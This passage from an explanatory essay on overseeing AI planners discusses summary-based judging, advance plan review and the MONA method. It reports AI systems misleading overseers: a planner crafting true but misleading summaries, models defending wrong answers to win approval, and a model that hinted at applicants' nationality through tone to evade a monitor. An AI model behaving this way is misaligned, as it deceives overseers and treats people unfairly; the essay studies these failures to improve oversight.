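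The remaining remedy is to show the proxy a summary of the complete solution. The proxy would not follow every detail, but it could judge the whole imperfectly, and the planner might learn people's real intent from those judgements, as strong models learn from weak teachers. This repairs the main weakness in the analogy, because the planner now gets some feedback on combinations of parts. A summary could also reveal faults that depend on many parts, such as a bank's plan to profit from its poorest customers.

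Mai and colleagues do not specify who writes the summary. The planner is the obvious candidate, since the proxy cannot follow the whole solution, but then the model being judged chooses what the proxy sees. It could mislead the proxy with a true summary. For example, "The program ranks children by how hard they find the journey and gives each child a place" is true of both school programs, although one of them uses the ranking only to decide which letters to send first. If approval of the summary is rewarded, training will favour whatever wording the proxy approves, much as language models trained on people's approval learned to defend wrong answers.

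A separate model that isn't rewarded for getting the solution approved could write the summary. Developers could also test summaries against what the solution does. A reader of the sentence above would expect the program to assign children who use wheelchairs to nearby schools. If it sends many of them across the city, the summary is misleading, and developers can find this out without understanding how the program works.

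### Reviewing the plan before anyone acts on it

A judge could also review the whole plan before the system carries out any of it, when the delivery company, for example, could still cancel its depot. A plan is usually shorter than the work that follows from it, and its reviewer can notice missing steps, such as a blood test for a patient on a new medicine. If nobody arranges that test, the proxy has no faulty part to mark down. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing systems for monitoring AI agents mainly check whether the agent is doing something forbidden, so they can overlook its failure to do something required.

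Direct evidence on whether people review plans well is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started. In one task, the plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent then left out a payment. Nobody got the right result on that task without editing, compared with 10 to 13% with editing.

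But editing made good plans worse. Three plans started with a perfect quality score of 5, and people's changes lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of these tasks, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 79%. People also tended to trust the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The tasks were short and had right answers, so we can learn little from them about whether people can tell if a long plan fits their values.

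Explanations may help reviewers. In a small study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, people judged plans more accurately when the language model explained them. Letting the model refine its plans did not make people's judgments significantly more accurate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots and similar systems, warns that a planner told to redo a bad plan may still settle on an unsafe one after several attempts.

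*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that advance approval can improve training. It studies cheating that takes several steps, none of which would be enough by itself. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Later results do not affect the reward, so the AI gains nothing by using one step to prepare a trick for the next.

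In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that using nationality earned a higher score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, although the rewards for each step were the same.

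Mai and colleagues' planner could learn in a similar way if a judge approved its split and its proposed recombination in advance, and the verifier's final score did not reward the earlier choices. But the planner would then not learn good plans whose value the judge couldn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Their method also doesn't address faults within a single step. If the planner writes the whole school program in one step, the judge still has to understand that program. They therefore recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but no larger.

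Approval of a plan can also go out of date before the work is finished. Even if the delivery company's owners had approved the whole diesel plan at the start, they would have needed to review it again after changing their minds about clean air.
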